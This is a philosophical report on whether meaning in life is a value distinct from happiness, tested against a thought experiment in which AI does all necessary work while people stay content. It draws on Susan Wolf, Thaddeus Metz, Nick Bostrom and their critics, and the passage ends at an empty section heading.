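# Meaning in life as a value separate from happiness in a future run by AI

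## The question and the ideas it rests on

Meaning in life is the quality that makes an individual life significant or worthwhile. Philosophers in the English-speaking analytic tradition have treated it as a field of its own only since the 1980s. Most of them hold that meaning differs from happiness, since a life can have much of one and little of the other. They also broadly agree, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007), that meaning is good for its own sake and comes in degrees. A change in how people live could therefore reduce meaning without eliminating it.

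If one person can be happy without a meaningful life, everybody could be at once. AI might one day do everything that needs doing, do it better than people can, and keep people comfortable and cheerful. Many suspect that people would then have lost something of value. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) cites a recent US poll in which 67% of respondents said that people need jobs in order to have purpose and dignity. The figure doesn't show whether respondents thought of purpose as one of the things that make people happy or as something worth having besides happiness. If purpose matters only because it makes people happy, the worry doesn't apply to a future that keeps people happy by other means.

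### The contented future

The worry about meaning is easier to isolate in an imagined future where nothing else goes wrong, which this report calls the contented future. AI grows the food, runs the power stations, treats the sick, teaches and does the research, and it does each of these better than any person or team could. The arrangement is permanent, and people have no prospect of catching up. Everyone is secure, nobody is poor, and people are free to spend their days as they like. They still cook, garden, study, play music, raise children, fall in love and quarrel. But they no longer have to do any necessary task themselves, because if they stopped, AI would bring about the same result or a better one.

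The case holds happiness fixed, but researchers measure several things under similar names. Chan and colleagues separate affective wellbeing (how much pleasant and unpleasant emotion a person feels), evaluative wellbeing (how satisfied the person is with life on reflection) and eudaimonic wellbeing (which covers purpose, autonomy and personal growth). In the contented future, people's moods are at least as good as they are now, and people are at least as satisfied with their lives. The case leaves open whether they would also report as much purpose.

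This assumption is generous, because a real transition to an automated economy could make many people miserable. Chan and colleagues report that people who lose their jobs against their will become markedly less satisfied with their lives. Such misery would be a serious but familiar harm, and people can object to it without a theory of meaning. The contented future is a thought experiment that leaves out such harms to see whether any objection remains.

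The contented future also differs from the AI-run life that *Meaning in Life in AI Ethics* (Nyholm and Rüther, 2023) uses to raise the question. In its example, an app picks someone's breakfast, a car seat detects a little extra weight and suggests a stop at the gym, and a language model drafts an affectionate message to the person's partner. At work, the person mostly watches over machines and agrees to their suggestions. This life seems to lack something, partly because the person has stopped thinking and choosing. People in the contented future can think, choose and exert themselves as much as they like. If their lives still lack something, idleness can't explain it, so the reason must be that nobody needs their efforts.

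### What "nobody has lost any welfare" would mean

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Whether people in the contented future could be worse off without being less happy depends on what welfare consists in. Philosophers usually sort the answers into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains each one and the cases that pose problems for it.

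Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. For them, "nobody has lost any welfare" means that this balance is at least as good in every life as it was before, which is true of the contented future by definition. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined an experience machine that could give a person any experience they valued, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of their life. The person would not know that none of it was real. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in. Hedonists can reply that this intuition is a poor guide because people who value activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure from them, so we would expect to have such intuitions even if only pleasure benefited us.

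Desire theorists hold that a life goes well when the person gets what they want. People often want something to be true of the world, so feeling satisfied isn't enough. A person in the experience machine who wanted to write a great novel hasn't written one. On this theory, "nobody has lost any welfare" means that people's desires are fulfilled as well as before. Whether that is true in the contented future depends on what people want. A person who wants a disease cured gets what they want, but a person who wants to cure it themselves doesn't, even if they feel cheerful.

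People's desires can also narrow to match what is available to them. A generation that grows up in the contented future might never want to be needed, and a simple desire theory would then imply that they had lost nothing. A standard counterexample to such theories casts doubt on that result. A young man who has lived in a monastery since early childhood chooses to stay, having no conception of life outside as a cook or a gardener, yet one of those lives might have been better for him. Some desire theorists therefore ask what people would want if they were fully informed. They would ask whether the contented generation would want to be needed if they understood what being needed had been like.

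Objective list theorists hold that certain things, commonly including knowledge and friendship, benefit a person and that their value doesn't reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. On this view, "nobody has lost any welfare" means that people have as much of the listed goods as before, or enough extra of some to make up for having less of others. If accomplishment is on the list and AI leaves people with less of it, they may be worse off even if they are as happy as before.

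So we know that people in the contented future are happy, but not whether their lives go well for them. How much someone needs the idea of meaning therefore depends on their theory of welfare. A hedonist who feels that something is missing from the contented future has to look for it outside welfare, and a separate value called meaning is an obvious candidate. A list theorist can add the missing thing to the list of what makes a life go well, and may not need a separate value.

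### Meaning, the sense of meaning and morality

Questions about the meaning *of* life concern humanity or the universe as a whole, such as whether God made us for a purpose or why anything exists, while questions about meaning *in* life concern the lives of individual people. Hammerton points out in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life* that someone can coherently hold that the universe has no ultimate point and that particular lives are meaningful because of their connection to valuable things. The question about the contented future is about meaning in life, asked about a great many people at once. Whether people or AI run the hospitals, for example, might well affect how meaningful a nurse's life is, even though it has no obvious bearing on the purpose of the universe.

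A sense of meaning is a person's own feeling or report that life is meaningful. Psychologists often treat this as meaning itself. People taking the widely used Meaning in Life Questionnaire rate ten statements from 1 (absolutely untrue) to 7 (absolutely true). *Personal Values and Psychological Well-Being Among Emerging Adults* quotes items such as "My life has a clear sense of purpose". But people can be wrong about whether their lives are meaningful. Kauppinen (2014), in *Meaning and Happiness*, imagines someone who spends a lifetime filling in timesheets that others will shred unread. Even if this person enjoys the work and sincerely believes it is worthwhile, their life will have very little meaning.

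Kauppinen's main opponent on this point is Richard Taylor. Taylor imagined that the gods who condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone uphill for ever also injected him with a substance that made him long to roll stones. He concluded that Sisyphus's life would then have meaning in the only sense available, which is meaning for Sisyphus himself. If Taylor is right, a contented humanity that felt its life was meaningful could hardly be wrong about that. Most philosophers in the field side with Kauppinen at least in part. On Susan Wolf's influential account, for instance, meaning requires active engagement with something worth loving, and the injection would not make the stone worth loving.

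Kauppinen argues that felt meaning is one of the components of happiness, alongside mood and other emotions. If so, people in the contented future could lose their sense of meaning and stay equally happy only if something else in their emotional lives improved to compensate. They could still lose meaning itself without feeling any different.

Whether a life is morally good is a separate question from whether it is happy or meaningful. In *The Good Life Paradox*, Hammerton asks readers to compare two people on their deathbeds, one who lived long and comfortably among family and friends and another who gave everything to a fight against injustice and suffered greatly for it. The life that went better for the person living it may not be the one that was more meaningful or more virtuous. Meaning also differs from virtue, since making a scientific discovery or becoming an excellent dancer can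 add meaning to a life without making anyone a better person. So even if everyone in the contented future were kind and honest, we could still ask whether their lives had meaning. People whose lives have little meaning still have the same moral standing and claim to respect as anyone else.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

How much people would lose in a contented future run by AI depends on how much AI can do better than they can. In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) describes a "solved world" in which human effort serves no practical purpose, and he distinguishes two levels of human redundancy on the way there.

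Redundancy is shallow when society no longer needs people's paid work. A bookkeeper who loses her job to software that keeps the accounts at almost no cost still has to study if she wants to learn Italian. Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, reports that Bostrom regards this as the lesser problem and would meet it with a culture of leisure that teaches people to live well through art, sport, nature, games and conversation. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, calls this kind of reply common and finds it too quick, because it overlooks how deeply meaning is embedded in the lives people already have. The reply also depends on there being other activities in which people's efforts still make a difference.

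Deep redundancy threatens those other activities too, because hardly anything then requires effort, even learning. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom explains what it would take to put a skill straight into someone's brain. A machine would have to read how the person's synapses are configured and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out which changes would add the skill without damaging what is already there or altering the personality too much, and make those changes, perhaps across trillions of connections. Bostrom considers this a task for mature superintelligence, and until then the best way to learn is still by reading, thinking and talking. With such a procedure, the bookkeeper could wake up speaking Italian. She could still study a grammar book, but she would no longer need to do so to speak the language.

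AI may not make some activities redundant, because it matters who does them. Bostrom's examples are priests, prostitutes and politicians, whose clients or voters might insist on a human being even if a machine had the same skills. Whether such an activity is redundant depends on how one describes its result. For example, AI can supply the result if it is described as a well-delivered sermon, but not if it is described as a sermon from a fellow human being.

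The contented future goes well beyond shallow redundancy, in which AI outdoes people only at jobs. Here AI is also better at unpaid tasks such as raising children. This future need not include brain editing, but whether it does matters a lot to anyone whose main pleasure is slowly getting better at something.

### Three people in the contented future

Nyholm and Rüther's list of typical sources of meaning includes advancing knowledge through science, raising children wisely and demonstrating a refined skill. Redundancy affects each of these differently, as it does the following three people.

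A medical researcher studies an inherited heart disease. She designs experiments, argues with colleagues about the results and sometimes works out something none of them had understood. AI would make all her discoveries sooner, so no patient is better off for her work. She knows this, but she still finds the problems absorbing and is delighted when an experiment succeeds. *All Play and No Work?*, a paper on AI and what it calls existential unemployment, treats her situation as harder than ordinary job loss, because people value research for its own sake and AI's greater efficiency might make even that pointless. Bostrom told Bi that he had long thought of philosophy as having a deadline, after which better minds would overtake present efforts, so he chose questions where it might matter to have the answer now instead of in a few hundred years. The researcher has no such questions left, because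 AI would answer any question she chose sooner than she could.

A father bathes his four-year-old daughter, reads her the same book every night and comforts her when she wakes, though he is sometimes tired and snaps at her. He loves her and, on most days, loves looking after her. An AI could do the same work with more patience, and she would probably grow up a little more secure for it. Unlike the researcher's persistence, then, his may leave someone else, his daughter, worse off. Ginevra Davis writes in Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* that if a child would be better off with an AI nanny, every instance of what Bostrom calls "D.I.Y. parenting" does some harm. But Bostrom suggested to Bi that switching to a perfect surrogate would lose the value of continuing the existing relationship, even if nobody noticed.

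The third person is an amateur cellist who meets three friends on Sundays to play quartets. She practises most mornings, has been stuck on one passage since the spring, and looks forward to Sunday all week. Machines play the same music better than any professional. But nobody ever needed her to play, and recordings were better than her playing long before AI was. If an activity gets its meaning from being needed, her playing had little even before AI. If her playing did have meaning, AI does not seem to have taken any of it away, at least while she still has to practise. Under deep redundancy, she could gain the ability to play the difficult passage overnight, without practising, and would have to decide whether she wanted that.

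The literature contains three competing positions on these people and on the contented future as a whole. The first is that meaning is lost because AI breaks the link between what people do and what happens in the world, which the philosopher John Danaher calls the severance problem. Bostrom leans towards the second, that meaning survives because people can still love and appreciate what is good when they no longer produce it. The third is that there was no separate value to lose, because "meaning" is only another name for part of what makes a life go well for the person living it.

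## Susan Wolf's view: active engagement with something worth loving

Whether the researcher, the father and the cellist lose any meaning depends on where meaning comes from. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, two lectures given at Princeton in November 2007, the American philosopher Susan Wolf argues that a life gets meaning when a person loves things worthy of love and engages with them in a positive way. She calls this the Fitting Fulfillment View.

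### Reasons of love

Philosophers often divide reasons for acting into self-interest and what morality or the good of the world requires. Wolf thinks this leaves out much of what people care about most. She visits her brother in hospital, where he is irritable and in pain, and she stays up all night sewing a butterfly costume for her daughter. She doesn't believe that either act is good for her or that duty demands it. She acts out of love for her brother and daughter, and calls such reasons "reasons of love".

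People can also have reasons of love for music, plants or ideas. A cellist gives up comfort to practise because the music is beautiful. Wolf keeps revising a philosophy article past the point where it does her any good because she wants the argument to be sound.

Wolf defends only those acts of love that engage positively with a worthy object. A gardener who overwaters the plants he loves fails to engage positively, and a teenager who signs over his trust fund to a cult is devoted to something unworthy. Wolf holds that acts meeting both conditions can be fully justified even when something else would do more for the person or for the world. On her view, people in the contented future can be justified in spending a day on what they love even though AI does more good than anyone, because that justification never required doing the most good available.

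### Attraction, worth and engagement

In Wolf's best-known phrase, meaning arises "when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness", provided that the person can do something about it. The person must care deeply about something, it must be worth caring about, and the person must be actively engaged with it. Wolf arrives at the first two conditions by correcting two pieces of popular advice.

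One common piece of advice for a meaningful life is to find your passion. Wolf agrees that people who do what they love get a distinctive feeling of fulfilment, which a roller coaster or a hot fudge sundae doesn't provide. People put up with a lot of stress for it when they write books or nurse sick friends. But if only the feeling mattered, it wouldn't matter what they were passionate about. Wolf imagines people who feel fulfilled by smoking pot all day, devoting their lives to a pet goldfish, or making handwritten copies of *War and Peace*. If we still doubt that their lives are as good as they could be, fulfilment can't be all that matters.

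These projects fall short in different ways. Smoking pot does nothing for anyone else. The goldfish's comfort and one more copy of a masterpiece may each be worth something, but Wolf doubts that either is worth devoting a life to. She suspects that what people put into a project must be in some proportion to its value. The copyist's case most resembles the contented future, because the printing press made his labour redundant long ago.

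Many people are uncomfortable judging lives like these, so Wolf turns to Richard Taylor's injected Sisyphus, whom she calls Sisyphus Fulfilled. His task no longer bores him, but it still achieves nothing. His life feels as good as it can, so anything it lacks must be something other than a feeling.

Wolf even doubts that the injection did him good. She can think of only two ways someone could find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the drug makes him see something in it that isn't there, or it dulls his mind until he can't notice how futile the task is. Both would leave him worse off in one respect. She finds delusion more plausible, because finding something fulfilling, unlike enjoying a ripe peach, includes judging that it is good independently of oneself.

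The other piece of advice is to get involved in something larger than yourself. Wolf takes this to mean involvement with something whose value has its source outside yourself. She points out that "larger" can't refer to physical size, since Sisyphus's rock may be enormous. It can't mean "more important" either, because someone who devotes their life to a disabled partner is caring for one person, whose life matters only as much as their own.

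But contributing to such a thing isn't enough. Suppose that Sisyphus's stone-rolling, unknown to him, scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby community, or that the pot smoker's second-hand smoke eases the pain of a neighbour with AIDS. Wolf finds it hard to see how these benefits could make either life more meaningful if Sisyphus and the smoker don't care about them. To take more realistic cases, a conscripted soldier or an assembly-line worker may know that the work is valuable and still reasonably feel that something is missing.

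### How meaning differs from happiness

Wolf uses "happiness" to mean good experience, and she says that meaning is neither reducible to it nor a part of it. Many things that give life meaning are hard and painful, such as adopting a severely disabled child or moving to a war zone to help its victims. More fundamentally, people who want a meaningful life want their life to *be* a certain way, not just to feel that way. Wolf compares this to wanting not to be alone, a wish that merely feeling you have company doesn't satisfy.

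Meaning and happiness still overlap on Wolf's account, because a meaningful life must also be fulfilling, and fulfilment feels good. People in the contented future could therefore lose meaning if their projects stopped being worthwhile or if they stopped finding them fulfilling.

Wolf explains that we would mind because we tend to look at our own lives from the outside. We want to think well of what we see, and to share values with other people who could appreciate it too. She says a meaningful life is one that would not seem "pointless or gratuitous, even from an impartial perspective". An observer of the contented future might well call human effort gratuitous, since AI would have produced the same results without it.

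Wolf's earlier essay *Happiness and Meaning* (1997) presents meaning as an important element of a good life, so losing it is a loss to the person, and wanting to secure it is part of "an enlightened self-interest". Wolf repeats the point in the lectures, but on their last page she calls meaning a value distinct from both morality and self-interest. The two passages are consistent if "self-interest" on that page means only a person's happiness or the motive of pursuing it. When the father gets up at night to comfort his daughter, he does it for her sake rather than his own, but his life may still be better for him because he does.

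A French review in La Vie des idées (2025) reads Wolf this way, and takes her to hold that our good includes more than psychological happiness. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Wolf on the Meaning of Life*, a handout on a companion essay to the lectures, attributes a stronger claim to her: a lack of meaning is bad for a person even if she has no desire that meaning would satisfy. If that claim is right, a generation that had never wanted to be needed could still have lost something.

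On Wolf's view, if AI left people as happy as before but with less meaning in their lives, they would be worse off, because nothing would offset the loss. She doesn't say how much worse off. She also thinks there may be no answer as to whether a more meaningful life is better for a person than an easier, more pleasant one. So if AI made people much happier but their lives less meaningful, Wolf might have to leave open whether they had gained or lost overall.

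### What counts as active, and how much success it takes

Wolf says that to engage with something valuable, a person has to create it, protect it, promote it, honour it or actively affirm it in some other way. Recognising its value and feeling warmly towards it aren't enough. "Honour" and "affirm" are less clear than "create" and "protect", and could cover many activities. A cellist who plays a sonata alone at home surely honours it, but it's less clear whether someone who only listens to it does.

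Wolf's texts differ on which activities are worthy enough to give life meaning. In the lectures, eating fine chocolates, watching a television drama and walking in the woods are examples of things that are good only for the person who does them. A note to the 1997 essay discusses the list of things that make life worth living at the end of Woody Allen's film *Manhattan*, which includes Cézanne's apples and pears and the crabs at a restaurant. There Wolf allows that appreciating an accomplishment may be a worthy activity in itself, and that appreciating great chocolate might qualify too. At the other extreme is her character the Blob, who the MIT OpenCourseWare handout says spends day after day in front of the television with a beer. An attentive listener is somewhere between the Blob and the cellist. The more readily appreciation counts as worthy, the less meaning AI can take away, because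 it can make the music but can't do a person's listening for them.

Wolf also wants the engagement to go reasonably well. The lectures mention this only in passing, but the companion essay makes it part of the definition: a meaningful life is one "actively and at least somewhat successfully engaged" in projects of positive value. The MIT OpenCourseWare handout lists the lives, which she calls bankrupt, that led her to add this condition. Someone builds up a company to leave to their children, but new technology makes its product obsolete shortly before they retire. A scientist is weeks away from the result she has pursued all her life when someone else announces it. A person devotes years to a relationship that turns out to be a fraud. The scientist's work failed only because someone else finished first, and AI would put every scientist in the contented future in very nearly the same position.

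Wolf's book *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) includes comments by four critics, two of whom discuss the role of success. The poet and philosopher John Koethe asked whether a worthwhile project only has to be of a valuable kind, such as making art, or also has to turn out well. Wolf replied that success matters because meaning concerns whether a person's life is a proper source of pride from a detached point of view. But she said that how much success a life needs, and what kind, is a difficult question.

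Robert Adams, another critic, argued that a failed project can give a life as much meaning as anything can. His example is Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who was executed after his attempt to kill Hitler in July 1944 failed. Murphy (2021), in *Meaning and Mistakes in Philosophy and Life*, draws a similar thought from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*: a life might be meaningful because the person attempted something difficult and worthwhile and failed.

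Adams seems right about Stauffenberg, and if he is, either Wolf's requirement of success is too strict or "somewhat successfully" has to be read very loosely. The case suggests that an activity can be meaningful even if it fails. But what Stauffenberg attempted badly needed doing, and hardly anyone else was attempting it, so his case leaves open whether an activity can be meaningful when it is unnecessary.

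### Objections to the subjective condition

Several philosophers don't think a meaningful life requires people to love what they do. Thaddeus Metz ties meaning to the fundamental conditions of human existence, while Aaron Smuts and Ben Bramble tie it to the good that a life does in the world. On these views, a nurse who saved hundreds of lives but was bored throughout could have lived a very meaningful life.

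The vultures case is Wolf's best answer, but it doesn't quite apply to the nurse. Sisyphus has no idea that he is protecting anyone, whereas the nurse knows what her work does and means to do it. The case therefore shows that accidental benefits don't give a life meaning, but leaves open whether benefits produced deliberately but without joy do.

Adams suggests dropping the requirement about feelings and asking only that a person love something and act coherently for its sake. Someone who spoke with Stauffenberg the evening his plot collapsed thought he looked indescribably sad, but Adams sees no reason to think this sadness made his life less meaningful. Adams's version looks like an improvement on Wolf's wording, and it keeps what is most convincing in the vultures case, since Sisyphus doesn't love the people he protects.

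The objection matters for the contented future because dropping the subjective condition would make meaning harder to find there. If meaning came only from the good that people do in the world, their love of their work would add none, and AI would already be doing most of that good. On Wolf's account, people who do little good that AI wouldn't do anyway still fully meet the subjective condition, and need only find a worthy activity to love.

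### Objections to the objective condition

Wolf says that some projects are worth loving and others aren't, but she admits that she has no theory of what makes a project worth loving. She rejects the idea that a community's approval makes something valuable, because whole societies can be wrong about art and morals. She thinks it more promising to ask what a rational, sensitive and well-informed judge would value, but such a judge might only detect value without explaining what it is. Wolf calls this an unsolved problem in philosophy. Her working assumption is that almost anything many people have long valued is valuable.

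We can agree that nursing a friend is worth more than copying out a novel without agreeing on why, so the gap matters less in everyday cases. It matters more in the contented future, where most activities are no longer useful and we need to know what other worth they had. Wolf suggests that an activity is a better candidate for giving meaning if it is useful, or if it is challenging and helps people develop their abilities. AI would make most activities no longer useful, but they would still be challenging, short of deep redundancy.

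The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, another critic in Wolf's book, thinks the search for objective value is hopeless and risks elitism. He describes a student who began riding horses as a child, studied their history and made most of her close friends through riding. Haidt is sure she found meaning in it, and worries that her riding might count as worthless under a theory of objective value because it helps nobody. In his view, her "vital engagement", a mixture of absorption and personal significance that builds up over years, is enough for meaning. He doubts that people could become engaged in this way with racing lawnmowers or sitting on flagpoles, so he doesn't worry that his view would make pointless hobbies count as meaningful.

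In the lectures, Wolf answers the question "Who's to say?" with "no one in particular". She thinks nobody is an authority on what is worthwhile, but everyone can ask, compare experiences and correct mistakes. This reply deals well with the charge of elitism, because people can hold that some projects are better than others without claiming any special skill at telling which. In his introduction to the book, Stephen Macedo reports that she also welcomes the doubt Haidt wants to avoid, and is glad if a belief in objective standards leads people to ask whether horse breeding or analytic philosophy deserves so much attention.

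The philosopher Nomy Arpaly challenges the goldfish case. She argues that no normal adult could be fully fulfilled by keeping a goldfish. Someone who claimed to be would probably be deceiving herself, because her life would lack intimacy with other people, the satisfaction of learning and the pride of doing something well. Arpaly then imagines a child with an intellectual disability, living in an institution, who learns with immense effort to look after a goldfish. The task stretches his abilities and brings other people to him, and it gives his life meaning. Since the goldfish is the same in both cases, Arpaly concludes that facts about what fulfils people explain the difference, without any need for objective worth.

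Arpaly's argument works better against the goldfish example than against the Sisyphus one, since an injection from the gods could presumably make anything fulfilling. But it gives reason for hope about the contented future. Intimacy, learning, effort and pride are all still available there, at least until deep redundancy, and her list doesn't include being needed.

### Why it should be me

In *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?*, Joshua Lewis Thomas accepts Wolf's account of what meaning is but argues that love can't explain why people want it. He imagines two scientists, Andy and Beth, who could each cure cancer but have to compete for a single grant. Beth only wants people to stop suffering, so she doesn't mind which of them gets the money. Andy wants a meaningful life, so he wants to be the one who finds the cure, even if Beth's would be cheaper and more effective.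 Thomas concludes that the desire for meaning is closer to a selfish kind of love. He suspects the desire comes from a wish to leave some trace of ourselves when we die.

If we put AI in Beth's place, the example describes the contented future. A researcher who loved only her patients would be delighted that AI had cured them. Any complaint would come from wanting to contribute herself.

Wolf's lectures contain part of a reply. She traces the interest in meaning to a need to think well of oneself from an outside point of view. Thomas acknowledges that she discusses this need, which is a concern with one's own life and fits her claim that meaning is part of a person's good. Thomas's argument still weakens her view somewhat, because reasons of love favour whatever is best for the patients and don't by themselves give the researcher any reason to regret that someone else provided it.

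### Applying the conditions to the three people

Wolf's lectures don't discuss AI, so this is an application of her conditions to cases that she didn't consider.

All three people love what they do. But Wolf thinks fulfilment includes judging the activity to be worthwhile, and the researcher's judgement could be mistaken. If she can feel fulfilled only by forgetting that AI would get her results sooner, she is a little like Sisyphus after the injection. She is under no illusion, though, if she finds the disease fascinating and knows that no patient is waiting for her results.

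The father's case is clearest, because his daughter is worth loving no matter who else could look after her. The cellist's case is also strong, because Wolf lists the effort to become an excellent cellist among activities that seem valuable even when they don't obviously improve anyone's welfare. Wolf also lists adding to our knowledge of the world, but the researcher may not be adding anything. If AI already has each result or soon would, her papers may resemble the handwritten *War and Peace*. But her work demands everything she has, whereas copying is mechanical. Wolf also finds the copyist's devotion excessive partly because he could be doing so many better things, while the researcher has no more useful work to neglect.

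The cellist is actively engaged, and her playing goes well enough, though she has been stuck on one passage since spring. Koethe mentions that one possible measure of artistic success is whether an artist helps to keep an art going, regardless of how important their own work is. He finds the idea hard to spell out, but it suits an amateur quartet. She never aimed to play better than everyone else, so the fact that machines play better doesn't make her project a failure.

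The father is active too, and he succeeds if success means that his daughter flourishes. She might flourish slightly more with an AI, though, and reasons of love concern her good. Thomas describes a man who steps aside because the woman he loves would be better off with a rival. The father might similarly have good reason to hand over some tasks, such as those he does when he is tired and likely to snap. But Wolf visits a friend in hospital partly to assure him that his friends care about him, and a more skilful visitor couldn't do that in her place. By turning up every night, the father also shows his daughter that he loves her.

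The researcher comes closest to one of Wolf's bankrupt lives. If her project is to cure patients, or to be the first to know something, AI defeats it. But unlike the scientist who loses a race by a few weeks, she knows this when she starts, and can choose a project at which she can succeed, such as understanding the disease. It is less clear whether that project has the right kind of worth. Her understanding might be good only for her, like the chocolates, and Wolf requires a value that goes beyond that. Or it might be good in itself that a human being understands how a heart fails, even if a machine understood it first. We can't use Wolf's conditions to decide between these without an account of worth, which she says nobody yet has.

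## Thaddeus Metz's view: meaning as a good that pleasure cannot supply

Wolf admits that she can't say what makes a project worth loving. Thaddeus Metz tries to explain it in *Meaning in Life* (2013), which reviews about a century of English-language work on the subject and ends with his own theory. Unlike Wolf, he thinks loving what you do can add to its meaning but isn't necessary for it, and he counts Vincent van Gogh and John Stuart Mill among the unhappy people whose lives had meaning.

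### What the word "meaning" covers

Metz doesn't think "meaning" has a single definition. His *Précis of Meaning in Life* describes a family of related ideas, none of which covers everything philosophers discuss under that name. Stephen Kershnar's *Thad Metz's Fundamentality Theory of Meaning in Life* lists three of them: which ends, besides one's own pleasure, are most worth pursuing for their own sake; how a person can rise above their animal nature; and what in a life merits great esteem or admiration. The *Précis* adds a fourth, about the kind of story a life makes.

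The first idea excludes a person's own pleasure by definition. A hedonist can accept the definition and reply that no other end is worth pursuing for its own sake, so Metz needs examples to show that some are.

In the contented future, a life could fit one of these ideas without fitting the other. A cellist who masters a difficult sonata may deserve admiration even if nobody needed her to play it. But it is harder to name an end worth pursuing if AI would achieve it anyway.

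### How meaning differs from pleasure

In *Happiness and Meaningfulness*, Metz (2009) draws six contrasts between happiness and meaning. He uses "happiness" to mean pleasant experience. He takes helping others and being creative as typical sources of meaning because nearly everyone in the field agrees on those two.

Pleasure is something a person feels, but for Metz meaning comes mainly from what a person does, which includes thinking a problem through. Only wishing that others would get help, and being glad when they do, doesn't make a person's life meaningful. So people in the contented future couldn't get much meaning from being pleased that AI cures the sick.

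How good a pleasure is depends only on how it feels. The pleasure of hearing music is the same whether it comes through the eardrums or from electrodes in the brain. How meaningful an action is depends partly on what led to it and what comes of it. Metz finds more meaning in creative work that results from long training than in the same work done after taking a pill, and more in digging a ditch that stops a flood than in digging one that was likely to stop it but didn't.

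Luck alone could provide all of someone's happiness, for example if a scientist put them in an experience machine. But it can't make a life meaningful, because meaning has to come from the person's own actions. If a scientist took control of someone's behaviour and made them help others, that wouldn't give the person's life meaning. Luck could still deprive a life of all meaning, for example if an accident left the person unable to act.

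Meaning and pleasure also call for different attitudes. We admire people for what makes their lives meaningful, but it makes no sense to admire someone for feeling pleasure. It makes sense instead to want a pleasure to continue. A person who volunteers for a boring job to spare others deserves admiration, and can still reasonably want the boredom to end.

Pleasure stops at death, but Metz thinks a life can gain meaning afterwards, as van Gogh's did when people came to love his paintings. He also thinks meaning can be worth dying for, as when a parent dies to save a child, but one's own pleasure never is.

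The last contrast adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. You wake from surgery with amnesia and learn that you either had a great pleasure yesterday or will have a smaller one tomorrow. Most people would hope that the smaller pleasure is still to come. Now suppose that you either created a masterpiece in the past or will write a mediocre poem. Metz expects most people to hope that they created the masterpiece. If he is right, the first generation in the contented future could be glad of what they did before AI took over, but their grandchildren would have no such achievements to look back on.

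The examples make a good case that meaning isn't pleasure, although the first contrast partly follows from choosing two kinds of action as typical of meaning. But pleasant experience is narrower than welfare. A list theorist who counts achievement as part of welfare could accept nearly everything Metz says here and say it describes how achievement differs from pleasure. So the contrasts support the claim that people could lose meaning while staying happy, but they don't show that people could lose it without being worse off.

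### Kershnar's first objection

Kershnar argues that if meaning is either intrinsic value (the value something has because of its own nature) or an item on the list of things that make a life go well, philosophers already have theories of it. If it is something else, he can't see what it is or why anyone should care about it.

Metz (2014), in *Meaning as a Distinct and Fundamental Value*, replies that meaning isn't intrinsic value because, as the ditch example shows, it can depend on things outside the action and even outside the life. Kershnar, in *Meaning in Life Does Not Exist and Would Not Focus on Rationality*, answers with an example of two identical men who dig identical ditches. One ditch helps people, while the other, by freak chance, creates a swamp that breeds a new malaria, which birds carry to another continent. Kershnar doesn't believe this makes the second man's life less meaningful.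 His example is less damaging to Metz's view than it looks, since Metz has in mind results that a person could foresee.

Metz argues that meaning isn't an item on the list either, because people can gain meaning by giving up the items on it. A professor agrees to run his department, with its dull meetings and paperwork, so that his colleagues can do more rewarding things. A passenger gives up the last seat in a lifeboat. Kershnar replies that gaining one good can make someone lose all the others. Courage may be good for an army officer and also get him killed, but that doesn't show that courage can't be on the list.

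Kershnar has the stronger argument. Metz's examples show that a life can gain meaning while getting worse overall, but the same is true of knowledge. If meaning is on the list of goods that make up welfare, people who lost it in the contented future would have lost some welfare, and their happiness would make the loss hard to notice. The loss would be just as real, but it would not be evidence that meaning is a value separate from welfare.

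### The fundamentality theory

Metz's theory of what makes a life meaningful began as an attempt to explain the greatest examples. In *The good, the true, and the beautiful*, Metz (2011) asks what Nelson Mandela, Mother Teresa, Darwin, Einstein, Dostoyevsky and Picasso have in common, at least as people usually picture them. It can't be total absorption in something, because people also become absorbed in video games. Richard Taylor came to think it was creativity, but Mother Teresa wasn't being creative when she emptied bedpans. It also can't be doing what everyone would approve of from an impartial point of view, since everyone might approve of a scheme to trim people's toenails.

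Metz thinks these people all dealt with something deep. In the first version of his theory, great meaning comes from "positively orienting our rational nature in a substantial way" towards what he calls the fundamental conditions of human existence, which are those largely responsible for many of its other conditions.

Our rational nature includes more than reasoning in the ordinary sense. It covers every kind of intelligence that people characteristically have and other animals, even chimpanzees, lack. Desires and emotions are part of it if they respond to judgement, as anger does when it fades after we learn that nobody meant any harm.

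For Metz, a fundamental condition causes or explains much else in some area of human life. He hasn't settled whether causing or explaining matters more, but he distinguishes both from being merely necessary. For example, human life depends on no asteroid having wiped us out, but that fact explains very little about how people live.

On this theory, moral achievement is great when it supports people's ability to make their own decisions, because that ability shapes much of their lives. Mandela helped to free people from tyranny, while trimming toenails has almost no effect on what anyone can decide. In science, Darwin's theory of natural selection explains a vast range of facts about living things, but a theory of which personal ads get the most replies explains hardly anything else. In art, *Crime and Punishment* deals with guilt and morality, which shape much of human experience, whereas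 a novel about dust would be shallow even though its subject is universal.

The word "substantial" also matters. An heir who sends Oxfam a cheque he won't miss supports people's freedom to choose, but puts very little of himself into it. Someone who has only memorised Einstein's equation lacks a physicist's understanding of what it explains.

The final version of Metz's theory, in his 2013 book and reproduced in Kershnar's review, applies to whole lives. A life is more meaningful the more the person uses reason to support fundamental conditions, or to oppose what threatens them, without violating certain moral limits on degrading sacrifice. A life also gains meaning if its bad parts lead to better ones towards the end, in a way that makes a compelling and preferably original story. It loses meaning if the person works against fundamental conditions, or if the life makes a bad story. Kershnar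 objects that the theory is a loose collection of separate factors. Metz compares it to Kant's principle of morality, which has several parts but is still one principle.

### Love, and the depth of a single person

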